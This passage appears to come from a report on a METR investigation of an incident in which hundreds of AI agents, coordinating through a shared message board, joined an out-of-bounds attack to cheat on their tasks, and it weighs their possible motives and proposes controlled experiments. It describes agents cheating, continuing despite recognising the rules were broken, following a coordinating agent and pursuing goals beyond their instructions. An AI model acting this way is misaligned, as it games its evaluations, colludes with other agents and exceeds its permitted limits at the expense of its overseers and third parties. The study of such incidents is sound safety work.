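
The attack's growth doesn't fit the idea that agents were just repeating their own recent actions. When one agent made a breakthrough on July 11, hundreds dropped other projects to join in because the new opportunity seemed useful. Participation among agents already using the board rose from about 20 percent to more than 90 percent. But many had already spent a day or more trying to cheat, so the attack could still have continued a broader pattern of rule-breaking.

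Other agents' messages probably mattered as well. Agents that reached the board during the attack joined it very quickly, before they could have built up much of a record there. One agent recognised that the attack was out of bounds but continued, reasoning, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." It cited both the goal and the behaviour of others, and its reasoning doesn't show which was decisive.

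Messages could also act as instructions. Nine of 30 sampled agents had received work that traced back to a single coordinator. One researcher told METR that training to collaborate could explain why the agents followed such requests. Agents sometimes used messages to restrain each other too. When one asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, another objected that this would be social engineering, and the first dropped the idea. The agents seem to have given weight to what others approved or forbade, as well as imitating what they did.

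There is also evidence that the agents shared an objective. The coordinator seemed to lose interest in the attack once it found no sign that Hugging Face could help with its plan, although its transcript ended soon afterwards for unknown reasons. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Their instructions gave them no reason to do this, so any goal they were pursuing went beyond the one they were given. However, several of them believed they had little chance of passing anyway.

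The way the attack ended is little evidence of whether the agents would have stopped by themselves. Many of them, including the most important organisers, stopped running at the same moment early on July 12, and METR thinks an outside process probably ended their runs. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. Agents often recognised that the attack was out of bounds, but this rarely changed what they did. At least one refused to take part after concluding that another agent's activity was malicious.

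METR could not rerun the main model with edited histories because OpenAI had deactivated it and said that OpenAI's own researchers could not use it either. METR's conclusions about motives come from transcripts and messages. In these, each agent's own record, the messages it read and the goal it was pursuing all changed together, so the incident can't show which of them explains the agents' actions.

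GPT-5.6 Sol is still available, so researchers could safely simulate the same situation. They could stop an agent just before it joined the attack and prepare several versions of its history. One would replace its earlier cheating with honest attempts, another would remove the other agents' messages, and a third would keep the full history and add a truthful statement that no scorer reads the transcripts. If the agent still joined after the third change, when the attack no longer helped it or the others to pass, it could not be acting to get a passing score.
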